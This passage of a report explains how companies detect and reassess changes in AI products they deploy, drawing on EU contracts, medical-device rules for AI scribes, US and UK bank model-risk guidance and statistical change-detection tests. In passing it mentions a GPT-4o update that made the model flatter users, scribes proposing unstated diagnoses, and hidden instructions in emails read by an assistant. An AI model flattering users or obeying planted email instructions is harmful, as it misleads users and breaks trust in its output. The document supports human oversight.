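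Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud service customers in the EU a right to switch suppliers with no more than two months' notice. The supplier may still charge an agreed penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early, so a clause that waives the penalty after an unwelcome change remains valuable.

A contract should also say what happens if the supplier breaks its promise. A company that never received notice of mailbox search would find it hard to prove a financial loss, and may have little to claim without one. A right to terminate or a fixed credit on the next invoice avoids that problem.

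### Who can get them

A company with a few hundred licences can't normally rewrite its contract with Microsoft or OpenAI. Large suppliers sell the same product on the same terms to thousands of customers, and a promise to one customer about updates could require them to run a separate version for that customer. They have more reason to refuse such a promise than to refuse an off switch, which costs relatively little once it exists for everyone.

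Suppliers already vary their defaults for groups of customers. Microsoft initially left Anthropic's models off in most of Europe, and OpenAI leaves improved memory off in its healthcare product. In both cases, customers across a whole region or sector shared a legal or contractual reason. An individual customer asking for the same treatment has much less influence, even if its reasons are good.

Customers can gain influence by acting together. The Dutch government and universities jointly assess Microsoft's products and negotiate over the results, and Microsoft changed Copilot during those talks. Trade associations and groups of hospitals could do something similar. A shared list of required settings would probably achieve more than separate contract negotiations, because the supplier could meet it with one change to the product.

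A large retailer has much more leverage over a small recruiting software vendor, because it may be one of the vendor's most important customers. It could realistically get all five clauses. But the vendor can't keep a model available after its developer withdraws it, or give 30 days' notice of a change it discovers on the day it happens. The retailer should ask the vendor to name the model it uses, to use a fixed version where one exists, and to forward any notice from the developer within two working days.

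Customers who can't negotiate can still compare products by their settings. They can ask whether new functions are off by default, whether one control covers all of them and whether the supplier emails administrators before a launch. The answers may be a reason to choose one assistant over another of similar quality. It helps to ask before signing or shortly before renewal, when the supplier could still lose the sale.

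## How do medicine and banking treat updates to AI products in use?

Medicine and banking tie a product to a stated purpose and judge changes against it. A medical regulator can approve some of a manufacturer's updates in advance, but a new function outside the stated purpose usually needs a fresh assessment. Banks check a supplier's model before relying on it and keep checking it afterwards, although the main US guidance on these checks has excluded generative AI since April 2026. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose, so a deployer that wants to use these methods has to write down the assistant's purposes itself.

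### Updates approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, and a significant change can require another application. This is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain their software several times a year. The FDA therefore lets them submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

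Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan contains:

1. a description of the planned modifications
2. the method for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on the idea gives the example of intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. In its protocol, the manufacturer would have to specify which data it will use, how it will test the new version and what result counts as a pass. The impact assessment would cover, for instance, whether the new version could miss more emergencies among older patients even if it gives fewer false alarms overall. If the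 retrained software passes, the manufacturer can release it.

If the retrained software can also predict instability before it happens, and the manufacturer wants to sell it for that, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA because the plan doesn't cover prediction. Nurses might value the prediction more than the quieter alarm, but nobody has reviewed the evidence for it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

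Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a similar exemption, but most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own plans, whereas the FDA reviews a device manufacturer's plan. Either way, the plan governs the manufacturer, but a hospital should still ask whether a device has one, which changes it allows and how the manufacturer will announce them. An update can stay within its plan and still disrupt other equipment, as in CERRE's example of the ward alarms.

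### Significant changes to older devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation replaced earlier directives, but manufacturers can keep selling many devices certified under the old rules until 2027 or 2028, as long as they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. After a significant change, the device needs full certification under the new Regulation before the manufacturer can ship it again. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3* explains the guidance on which changes are significant, issued by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national authorities. The guidance uses five flowcharts, including one for software changes.

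According to a summary of the revised guidance from MDCG (2023), new clinical functions are usually significant changes, as are major algorithm updates that affect clinical results, but a security patch that adds no function is not. For example, the maker of a program that measures nodules in lung scans can close a security hole under the old certificate, but needs the new one to add an estimate of whether each nodule is malignant. Hospitals might have to wait a long time for that function.

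The guidance applies only to these older devices, but it suggests how regulators might treat the AI Act's similar exemption for older high-risk systems. Replacing the model inside a product would probably count as a major algorithm update under the guidance if it changed the clinical results.

### When an AI scribe becomes a medical device

An AI scribe, which regulators also call a digital scribe or ambient voice technology, records a consultation and writes it up. Suppose a clinic buys one that only transcribes. Over the next year the supplier adds summaries and referral letters, then suggestions of possible diagnoses, and finally the ability to order blood tests. Doctors still open the same application, but at some point the added features make it a medical device.

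On 29 July 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on when ambient voice products count as medical devices. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter co-signed by the MHRA's chief executive, some products intended only to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft correspondence or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review remain outside device regulation. Products intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or to take automated clinical actions, are devices. The MHRA's example of an automated action, quoted in HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026), is placing orders without a clinician's review.

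Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) makes a similar distinction. GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* reports that a scribe becomes a device if it analyses or interprets conversations, for example by producing a diagnosis or treatment recommendation that the practitioner never stated, but not if it only transcribes and translates them into written records. The supplier of a scribe that is a device must enter it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before supplying it.

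| What the scribe does | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | Not a device | Not a device |
| Summarises it for the clinician to review | Generally not a device | Not a device if it adds no analysis or interpretation |
| Suggests a diagnosis the clinician did not state | Device | Device |
| Places orders without the clinician's review | Device | Device if the scribe itself recommends the test or treatment |

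The British position on whether AI scribes that produce summaries are medical devices has changed. Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* described earlier NHS England guidance as following the MHRA's view that a scribe was a medical device if it produced summaries used for a medical purpose. A clinic that recorded its scribe as a device on that basis may now need to correct the record, even if the software hasn't changed. A classification can go out of date because the regulator changes its interpretation, so it helps to record which guidance the decision relied on.

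### Stated purpose and actual use

British and Australian regulators start from the manufacturer's intended purpose, but Australia's TGA also considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design, functions and marketing. This makes it harder for a supplier to add a diagnosis feature and still call the product a note-taker.

Some suppliers appear to have done roughly that. RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes a TGA review in which developers claimed that their scribes only summarised notes, while users reported that the scribes "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond what the clinician had said. The review relied on users' reports and didn't measure how often this happened, but it is still good evidence that a product's description can lag behind its functions.

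The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that the MHRA's approach could treat similar products differently depending on how their makers market them. It also fears that responsibility will fall mostly on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say the guidance leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

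The RCP's point about summaries is strong, because a doctor who reads "no history of heart disease" in a summary may decide against a test, whether or not the supplier intended the summary to support diagnosis. The MHRA could answer that treating every summarising tool as a device would burden a lot of low-risk software, and that its test doesn't let suppliers say whatever they like. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains that the intended purpose includes what the manufacturer says in its labelling and promotional material, so a supplier that advertises its scribe as catching missed diagnoses will struggle to argue that it only takes notes.

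Even so, a clinic may find it hard to check a scribe's regulatory status. The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* finds that UK clinicians lack support for doing so. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop where participants examined how functions and real use can change a product's classification. One test case was TORTUS, a scribe whose maker had declared it a device in the lowest risk class.

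### What clinics and hospitals have to do

NHS England expects much more of organisations that already use an AI scribe than most AI laws require of an ordinary deployer. These organisations need a process for reviewing any change in functions that could alter the product's regulatory status. NHS England also wants their contracts to include rights to manage such changes throughout the term, "including at AI model update milestones".

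A hospital must also keep a safety case and a hazard log under DCB0160, the English clinical safety standard for organisations that deploy health software. The log records what could go wrong and what the hospital does about it. When the scribe becomes able to order tests, the hospital should add "wrong test ordered" to the log and make somebody responsible for the remedy. The hospital should collect and analyse monitoring data separately from the manufacturer, and plan to retrain staff for updates and new functions. The supplier must still comply during a pilot, which can last up to four months.

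Staff can also expand what a scribe does without any update. NHS England warns that products built on large language models may introduce new functions unintentionally, or because of instructions that users type. A doctor might add "list anything I should have asked" to her note template, which would make the scribe comment on her clinical work. NHS England requires suppliers on its registry to build in safeguards against this, but these may fail, so a hospital could test them by recording a mock consultation in which an actor describes chest pain and the doctor names no diagnosis. If the note mentions angina, the scribe has gone beyond transcription. Repeating the test after each update would cost very little.

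The TGA's scribe guidance puts the main burden on suppliers, since the manufacturer is responsible for making the intended purpose clear and consistent. It encourages anyone with concerns about a product to report them, with screenshots. An Australian clinic whose transcription tool starts to suggest treatments can check the register and report the supplier if the tool isn't on it. The clinic would be wise to stop using the suggestions in the meantime.

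### How a bank checks a supplier's model

Banks use models to estimate things such as the chance that a borrower will default. Losses can follow if a model is wrong or somebody misuses it, and supervisors call this model risk. Suppose a bank buys a credit score from a vendor. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound practice would involve roughly these steps:

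1. **Inventory.** The bank lists the score with enough information to understand its risks. In practice that would include its purpose, its owner and the version in use.
2. **Validation.** People with the right expertise and enough independence examine the design, the data behind it and its limitations, generally before the bank first uses it.
3. **Monitoring.** The bank compares predictions with results. If the score predicts that 2% of a group will default and 3% do, the bank asks why.
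4. **Response to change.** If performance moves too far, or the bank wants to use the score for something else, it does further analysis and may adjust or replace the model.

Even if a vendor refuses to reveal its code or data, a bank still has to understand how the product works and whether it remains suitable. It can hire an outside firm to validate the product. If it has to start using a model before validation is complete, it should explain the limitations to the people involved and consider restricting the model's use. A company whose supplier has just switched on a new function could do the same, for example by limiting the function to five employees until somebody has assessed it.

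The guidance also treats a new use as a source of risk even when the model hasn't changed. If a bank applies a score designed for credit cards to mortgages, it should analyse the new use and review its controls.

### What US supervisors have in force

The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued this guidance on 17 April 2026. It replaced 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, which many articles on AI governance still cite as current. The 2011 text called for reviewing each model at least once a year and validating material changes. The new guidance sets no fixed interval and lets timing depend on factors such as how often and how much a model changes.

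The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, expects its guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is unenforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

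A footnote in the federal guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can thus have detailed federal guidance for a vendor's credit score but no comparable guidance for the assistant that summarises loan applications. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the exclusion for leaving banks to work out the difficult cases themselves. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these tools remain subject to supervisors' general expectations on risk management. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

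The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Despite its name, the framework covers ordinary workplace AI. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and now uses it for what it used to call artificial intelligence. It describes the framework as mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems.

Two of its ideas suit AI products that keep changing. First, it bases risk on what could go wrong and how much authority the bank hands over. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. An update that lets the drafting model start payments would then change its risk level even if the model's accuracy stayed the same. Second, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026),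 a bank may document the following before deployment and again after a material change:

- what the system is designed to do and what it is not designed to do
- who or what may start it
- which data and systems it may access
- which actions it could take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it.

The word "may" is deliberate, because the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks. It tells them what examiners might ask about.

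In September the agencies also proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on third-party risk, which covers suppliers in general. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) reports that comments are open until 16 December, so the 2023 guidance still applies.

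### The UK's rule on many small changes

The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), takes a broader approach. PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement in effect since May 2024, covers all types of model that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology", including vendors' models. UK Finance's *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23* adds that this includes models embedded in other products, such as fraud prevention software. The PRA's definition also covers models with qualitative outputs, so an assistant that writes credit assessments could fall within it. But according to PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), the statement applies only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller banks.

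The PRA expects these firms to have documentation detailed enough to validate their use of a vendor's model. That gives a bank good reason to press the vendor for information or choose another. Andrew Gadsden's *PRA SS1/23 and Third-Party AVMs* (2026), a guide to property valuation models, notes that the obligations fall on the regulated firms, not the vendors.

According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), the PRA also requires firms whose models recalibrate themselves to assess the sum of those changes over a sufficiently long period. If a valuation model raises its estimates by half a percent every month, each change looks small, but after a year the estimates are about 6% higher. A bank that compared each version only with the previous one would miss this. Other deployers have the same problem with assistants that change a little every few weeks, and they too can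 compare the current version with the one they originally approved.

### Whether a general-purpose assistant can fit these rules

An intensive care alarm and a credit score each have one task, and their makers can measure how often they succeed. Change plans and validation depend on such a measure, because someone has to decide in advance which result is good enough. An office assistant translates manuals, comments on spreadsheets and advises managers on awkward emails, and nobody can set one pass mark for all these tasks. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of such "multi-purpose bots".

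Suppliers would also have trouble writing the plan. A manufacturer can promise to reduce false alarms by retraining on more data, but suppliers of assistants may not know which features they will add next year. A plan that allowed "new productivity features" would allow practically anything.

A deployer can avoid much of this problem by defining its own purposes for the assistant, because it doesn't need to know whether the assistant is good at everything. The company with the text assistant might approve it for translating manuals, summarising supplier contracts and drafting meeting notes. To test the contract summaries, it could keep 40 old contracts whose expiry dates and penalty clauses it already knows, and require the assistant to get at least 38 right. It can then repeat the test after an update. The OCC's list of what a bank may document follows the same logic.

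Like any accuracy test, this one would not detect the addition of mailbox search. The company therefore also needs the other half of the OCC's list, which covers the data the assistant may reach and the actions it may take. If the approved use is limited to pasted text, mailbox search falls outside it however well it works, and the administrator knows to leave it off until somebody has assessed it.

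This works less well when the supplier provides no off switch or when staff ignore the list. It doesn't help much with tasks that have no right answer, such as advising a manager on how to handle a complaint. The company can leave those tasks off the list, or allow them and accept that its only real check is the judgement of the person reading the answer. Unlike a large bank, the company probably has no validation team, so it would do better to approve three tasks and test them than to approve thirty.

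## How can a deployer detect a change and decide what to reassess?

A deployer can detect most changes by comparing the product with a saved record of its version, settings, functions and test answers. The deployer then needs to redo only the parts of its assessment that the change affects. Comparing test answers can reveal that a model has got worse, but finding new abilities requires an inventory of functions, permissions and data access.

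### Versions, notices and settings

Pinning a model version is the simplest protection where a service allows it, but the deployer has to know whether the name it uses is pinned. A date in the name is no longer a reliable guide. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the short name `sonnet` refers to Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own API but to Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, so two teams with identical settings can be using different models.

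A deployer can often find out from the supplier's systems whether a model has changed. The request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model* returns the model ID behind an alias, and Microsoft shows the version of each deployment in its portal. A short script can check every morning and email someone if the ID or version has changed. This is particularly useful for preview models, because Microsoft upgrades all deployments of them.

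Even a pinned model can start to behave differently, because pinning doesn't freeze the software around it. Anthropic says updates to that software are the most likely cause of unexpected differences. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a March 2026 fix for a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images. The fix could improve some results without a change in the model's name.

Supplier notices can reveal changes that no test of the model's answers would find. On 29 May 2026, OpenAI extended the default retention of its prompt cache, which avoids reprocessing repeated text, to 24 hours for customers without a zero-retention arrangement. This did not change the model's answers, but it may have made the retention period in a customer's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) wrong. A named employee, with a deputy, should read these notices and record whether each one changes what the product can read, keep,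 send or do.

A configuration check compares the current settings with the approved ones. Since 26 May, OpenAI's API customers have been able to use software to manage which models their projects may call, how long OpenAI retains data and which of its hosted tools are available. An administrator can use these controls to stop a developer from quietly adding a tool to an approved application. For a ready-made assistant, the deployer can compare the administrator's settings page with an earlier dated copy, because a new setting is often the first sign of a new function.

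### A test with 300 prompts

A deployer can check whether answers have got worse by running the same prompts before and after an update. Suppose the company with the text assistant has 300 prompts taken from its approved tasks, each with a written rule for what counts as a pass. The assistant passes 291 before an update and 279 after it.

| | Passes after the update | Fails after the update |
|---|---|---|
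| **Passed before** | 273 | 18 |
| **Failed before** | 6 | 3 |

The pass rate has fallen from 97% to 93%, but models can answer the same prompt differently on different days, so the fall might be chance. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, ignores the 276 prompts whose result stayed the same. If the update made no difference overall, the other 24 should split roughly evenly between new failures and new passes. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

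(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.014, meaning that if the pass rate had not changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time. An exact calculation, which is more reliable with only 24 changed results, gives about 2.3%. Both results give the company good reason to investigate.

The deployer should start by reading the 18 new failures. If most are summaries that omit a contract's penalty clauses, staff should stop relying on contract summaries until somebody fixes the problem, even though six cases that used to fail now pass. If most are dates in the wrong format, a clearer instruction may be enough.

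If the company chose its prompts partly because the assistant had passed them, some of those passes were luck, and the count will probably fall on the next run even without an update. Using a fresh run before the update as the baseline keeps the company from mistaking that fall for an effect of the update. A company that tests weekly and investigates every p-value below 0.05 should also expect two or three false alarms a year.

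Deployers should keep their test prompts and answers in their own files, because a provider may close the platform that holds them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the scheduled closing date for the company's Evals platform, which customers used for such tests.

### When different doesn't mean worse

A failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability. The best-known study of changes in ChatGPT led to a dispute over this point.

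*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether 1,000 numbers were prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Customers could choose between the dated versions of each model, so the study measured the effect of an upgrade rather than detecting a silent change.

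The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes what a model can do (its capability) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behaviour). The first version of the study it examines had tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so it had apparently been poor at the task all along. The code results had a similar explanation. The June version added text around the code, and the study checked only whether the whole answer ran.

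In a revision that October, Chen and colleagues included 500 composite numbers, and the March version of GPT-4 still did much better. But they chose the numbers at random, and more than half of all composite numbers in their range are even, which makes them easy to recognise as composite. The critics had excluded numbers with any factor below 30. The revised figures therefore don't show whether GPT-4 lost any mathematical ability.

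For a deployer whose software runs the code automatically, a fall from 52% to 10% is a serious fault whatever the cause. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* accepts that changed behaviour can harm users as much as lost capability can. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If rewording the prompt restores the old result, the deployer can keep the model. If several rewordings fail, the deployer may need a different model.

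### Comparing outputs statistically

Test prompts cover only the tasks somebody thought to include. Researchers have developed more general tests that look for any shift in a model's output, including changes made without renaming the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two sets of answers to the same 25 prompts, with about ten answers per prompt in each set. They counted the positions at which two answers contain the same token, and used the average counts to calculate a distance:

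distance = agreement within the old answers + agreement within the new answers − 2 × agreement between old and new

Suppose two old answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer agree at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12, whereas an unchanged model would score close to zero. To judge whether 12 is large, the deployer can pool the old and new answers, split them at random many times, and count how often the distance is at least 12.

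In simulations, this method detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. They found that 11 differed from the models Meta had released, some by more than a different model would have. The researchers could use Meta's public parameters as a reference, but a deployer using a closed model has to save the model's answers before the change to have something to compare against.

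Later methods need far less text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends only the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its answer. It then compares the averages of their logarithms over time. Monitoring 189 endpoints this way found 37 suspected changes. However, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied these probabilities.

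*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids that limit by reading only the first token of each answer. The tester sets the model's randomness to its minimum, so the model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token. For some prompts, though, two tokens are tied as the most likely, and the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the two stops appearing.

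Five such prompts, with three answers to each, are enough for a check. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times on about a quarter of prompts, but it does this on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

The next table compares the methods on models that researchers deliberately altered. The score is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

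| Method | What it reads | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Multiple-choice answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied first tokens | The first token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

These scores need some caution. Largely the same team designed the benchmark and both of the cheapest methods, and that team tested the tied-token method on more models than the other methods. Model equality testing does worse here than in its own paper, partly because the benchmark includes changes as small as a single step of extra training, which many deployers wouldn't care about.

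Most deployers don't need hourly checks either. At the same prices, running the 100 algebra questions once a week would cost about $2 a year. For an ordinary company, the main expense of a test is staff time for writing the prompts and judging the answers.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched an entry in the change log of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. They detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so silent changes are probably much more common at some suppliers than at others.

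These methods can't identify what changed. New hardware could trigger the same alert as a new model, so they work best as a cheap way to decide when to run the 300 prompts. A pass also doesn't guarantee that nothing changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of companies that resell access to models, warns that an equality test covers only the samples it examines.

Small companies could also share the work. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests community-run "observatories" that would collect models' outputs for everyone to use. An observatory could detect a new version of a popular model, but it wouldn't have access to a company's own settings or data. These methods are also hard to use on ready-made assistants, because memory and connected files change the answers from one user to the next. As a practical substitute, a company can run a few dozen prompts by hand from a test account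 with memory off.

### Finding new abilities

None of these tests would reliably have found mailbox search, because it can arrive without affecting the assistant's other answers.

To detect a change, the deployer needs an inventory that lists each function, who can use it, which data it can reach, what it can do outside the conversation and whether the company has approved it. The deployer can automate some of this, since Anthropic lets customers query a model's capabilities with code. But these queries don't cover the product around the model, so somebody also has to check the settings page and the release notes.

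Somebody should also try requests that ought to fail. From an ordinary employee's account, a tester could ask the assistant to:

- find an email about an invented project that the tester has planted in the mailbox
- repeat a fact from yesterday's conversation
- open a web page
- send a message to a test address.

If one of these requests works even though the inventory lists the function as off, either the supplier has added something or somebody has changed a permission. Testing from two or three accounts in different departments makes sense because suppliers often release functions in stages.

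The inventory should also record what people use the assistant for, since a new use can call for a reassessment even if the software has not changed.

### Which changes should trigger a review?

Reassessing the whole product after every update would miss the least but take a lot of time. Google's Gemini API log alone had 56 dated entries in about nine months. A consultant estimated that adding one subprocessor to a DPIA takes half a day to a day. At that rate, reviewing every entry would take 28 to 56 working days, mostly on new models, retirements and billing.

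The Future Society instead proposes tiers of assessment in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or extend a model to new platforms would get a comprehensive assessment. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none, and safety improvements would be encouraged.

The tiers are meant for developers' commitments and for regulation, so deployers have to adapt them. A new iPhone app would get a full assessment under them, although it matters little to a company that blocks the assistant on phones. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users added no function, so a deployer could easily have put it in the lightest tier. Deployers are safer sorting changes by their effect on the company's own use, and running the test prompts even when the supplier calls a model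 update minor.

Periodic review doesn't depend on notices, but it can be slow. If silent changes arrive at random times, a deployer who reviews quarterly finds them after about six and a half weeks on average, and one who reviews annually finds them after six months. Those delays may be tolerable when a change makes summaries slightly worse, but they are much too long for an agent that can send email.

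For high-risk systems, CERRE suggests a periodic check, as a backstop, on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It adds that regulators should weigh this against the extra compliance work. Deployers of other systems can likewise check periodically whether small changes in their test results have added up to a large one.

Suppose each of six updates causes six new failures and three new passes among the 300 prompts. McNemar's statistic for each update is (6 − 3)² / 9 = 1.0, with a p-value of about 0.32, so none looks alarming on its own. But after all six, passes have fallen from 291 to 273. If the company compares the latest version with the one it approved and finds 24 new failures and six new passes, the statistic is 10.8 and the p-value is about 0.001.

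Security fixes need a different rule, because waiting for a review can leave a known vulnerability unpatched. Installing a fix first and testing afterwards will usually be safer, although neither CERRE nor The Future Society estimates the harm from such delays. If the supplier bundles a fix with a new function, the deployer should install the fix and leave the function off where the settings allow it.

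A reasonable policy combines these approaches:

| What has happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The product can read, keep, send or do something new, or a safeguard is weaker | Keep the function off or limit its use, and review the affected parts of the assessment |
| Staff have started using the product for a new kind of task | Pause that use and check its purpose, risks and legal classification |
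| The model has changed, or its answers have shifted without explanation | Run the test prompts and investigate significant failures |
| The supplier has issued a security fix | Install it at once and test afterwards |
| Three months have passed | Compare the product with the version the company approved |

### Disabling first at the European Parliament

A deployer that finds a new function can permit it, restrict it to certain people or data, disable it, or withdraw the whole product. Disabling the function is often the best temporary choice, because staff can keep using the rest of the product while someone assesses it.

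In February 2026, the European Parliament turned off built-in AI features on the tablets and smartphones it issues to members and staff, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). The features included writing assistants, text and web page summaries, and virtual assistants. They sent data off the device for processing in the cloud, and the IT department concluded that it couldn't guarantee their safety. Email, calendars and other everyday applications kept working.

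The Parliament didn't wait for evidence of a leak, which was sensible for an institution that handles draft laws and confidential letters. The decision also caused relatively little disruption, because people could still do their jobs without the features. A hospital that relied on an AI function for urgent work would also have to consider the harm from losing it.

Disabling features on work devices doesn't stop people from using AI elsewhere. The Parliament's memo also advised members to check the AI settings on their own phones and tablets, and not to let AI tools scan work emails or documents. The Next Web doesn't report any conditions for turning the features back on. A company that disables a function should set a review date and name the person who will decide whether to restore it. Otherwise, a temporary measure can become permanent because nobody revisits it.

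### Applying this to a staff assistant

In the spring, the company with the text assistant approved it for translations, contract summaries and meeting notes, all using pasted text. HR could also use it to copy applicants' qualifications into a table, but not to compare or rank people.

Suppose the vendor adds a memory feature first, on by default after two weeks' notice. The administrator should disable it before it starts. The legal classification still holds, since remembering that someone likes short meeting minutes doesn't give the assistant a high-risk purpose. The test results probably hold too, but memory adds stored text to some requests, so the company should run its test prompts with memory off and again with it on.

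The DPIA needs new entries on what the assistant stores, for how long, and how the company would find it after an access request. HR also has to correct any statement to staff that nothing carries over between conversations. After that, the company could permit memory for people who write the same kind of minutes every week. It should keep memory off for HR, where a remark about one applicant might resurface in work on another. If the supplier offers only one switch for the whole company, the company would do better to leave memory off for everyone, because the benefit is small.

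Mailbox access makes much more of the earlier work outdated. The results for pasted contracts remain useful, as do the retention periods for memory, provided the assistant doesn't start storing what it finds in emails. But the DPIA now has to cover people outside the company and the risk of hidden instructions in their emails. The company also has to correct its note to staff and check its notice to outsiders.

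Search alone doesn't make the assistant high-risk, but the company should check whether the supplier now promotes the assistant for recruitment and ask HR staff what they use it for. For now, the company should restrict the search function. Once it has updated the DPIA and the notices, five volunteers outside HR could try the function for a month, starting by testing the safeguards with a planted confidential email. The careers mailbox should stay disconnected.

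Nearly all of this work assumes that an employee reads each answer before anything happens, and agent functions undermine that assumption. The company's evidence about translations and summaries is still good for those tasks, but it is of little use for assessing a job with 15 steps. Testers therefore need to give the agent whole tasks in a test mailbox and check which messages it opened and what it tried to send. They also have to assess memory, mailbox access and sending in combination, even if the company has already approved the first two.

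The company should disable the agent for everyone at first. It could later permit narrow tasks, such as booking meeting rooms or drafting replies that an employee reads and sends. If the agent writes to outsiders itself, they need to know that they are dealing with AI. The agent should stay off for HR because, once the high-risk rules apply, there could be a dispute over whether the company had become the provider of a high-risk system if the agent started scoring applicants.

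The company should withdraw the assistant from HR if the supplier provides no way to keep the agent out of HR's mailboxes, or if the company discovers that the agent has already scored applicants. In the second case, it should also keep the logs and have a recruiter reconsider every application the agent marked down. Other departments could continue using the functions the company has approved for them. Withdrawing the assistant from the translators too would not help the applicants, and might lead the translators to paste manuals into a free chatbot that nobody has assessed.
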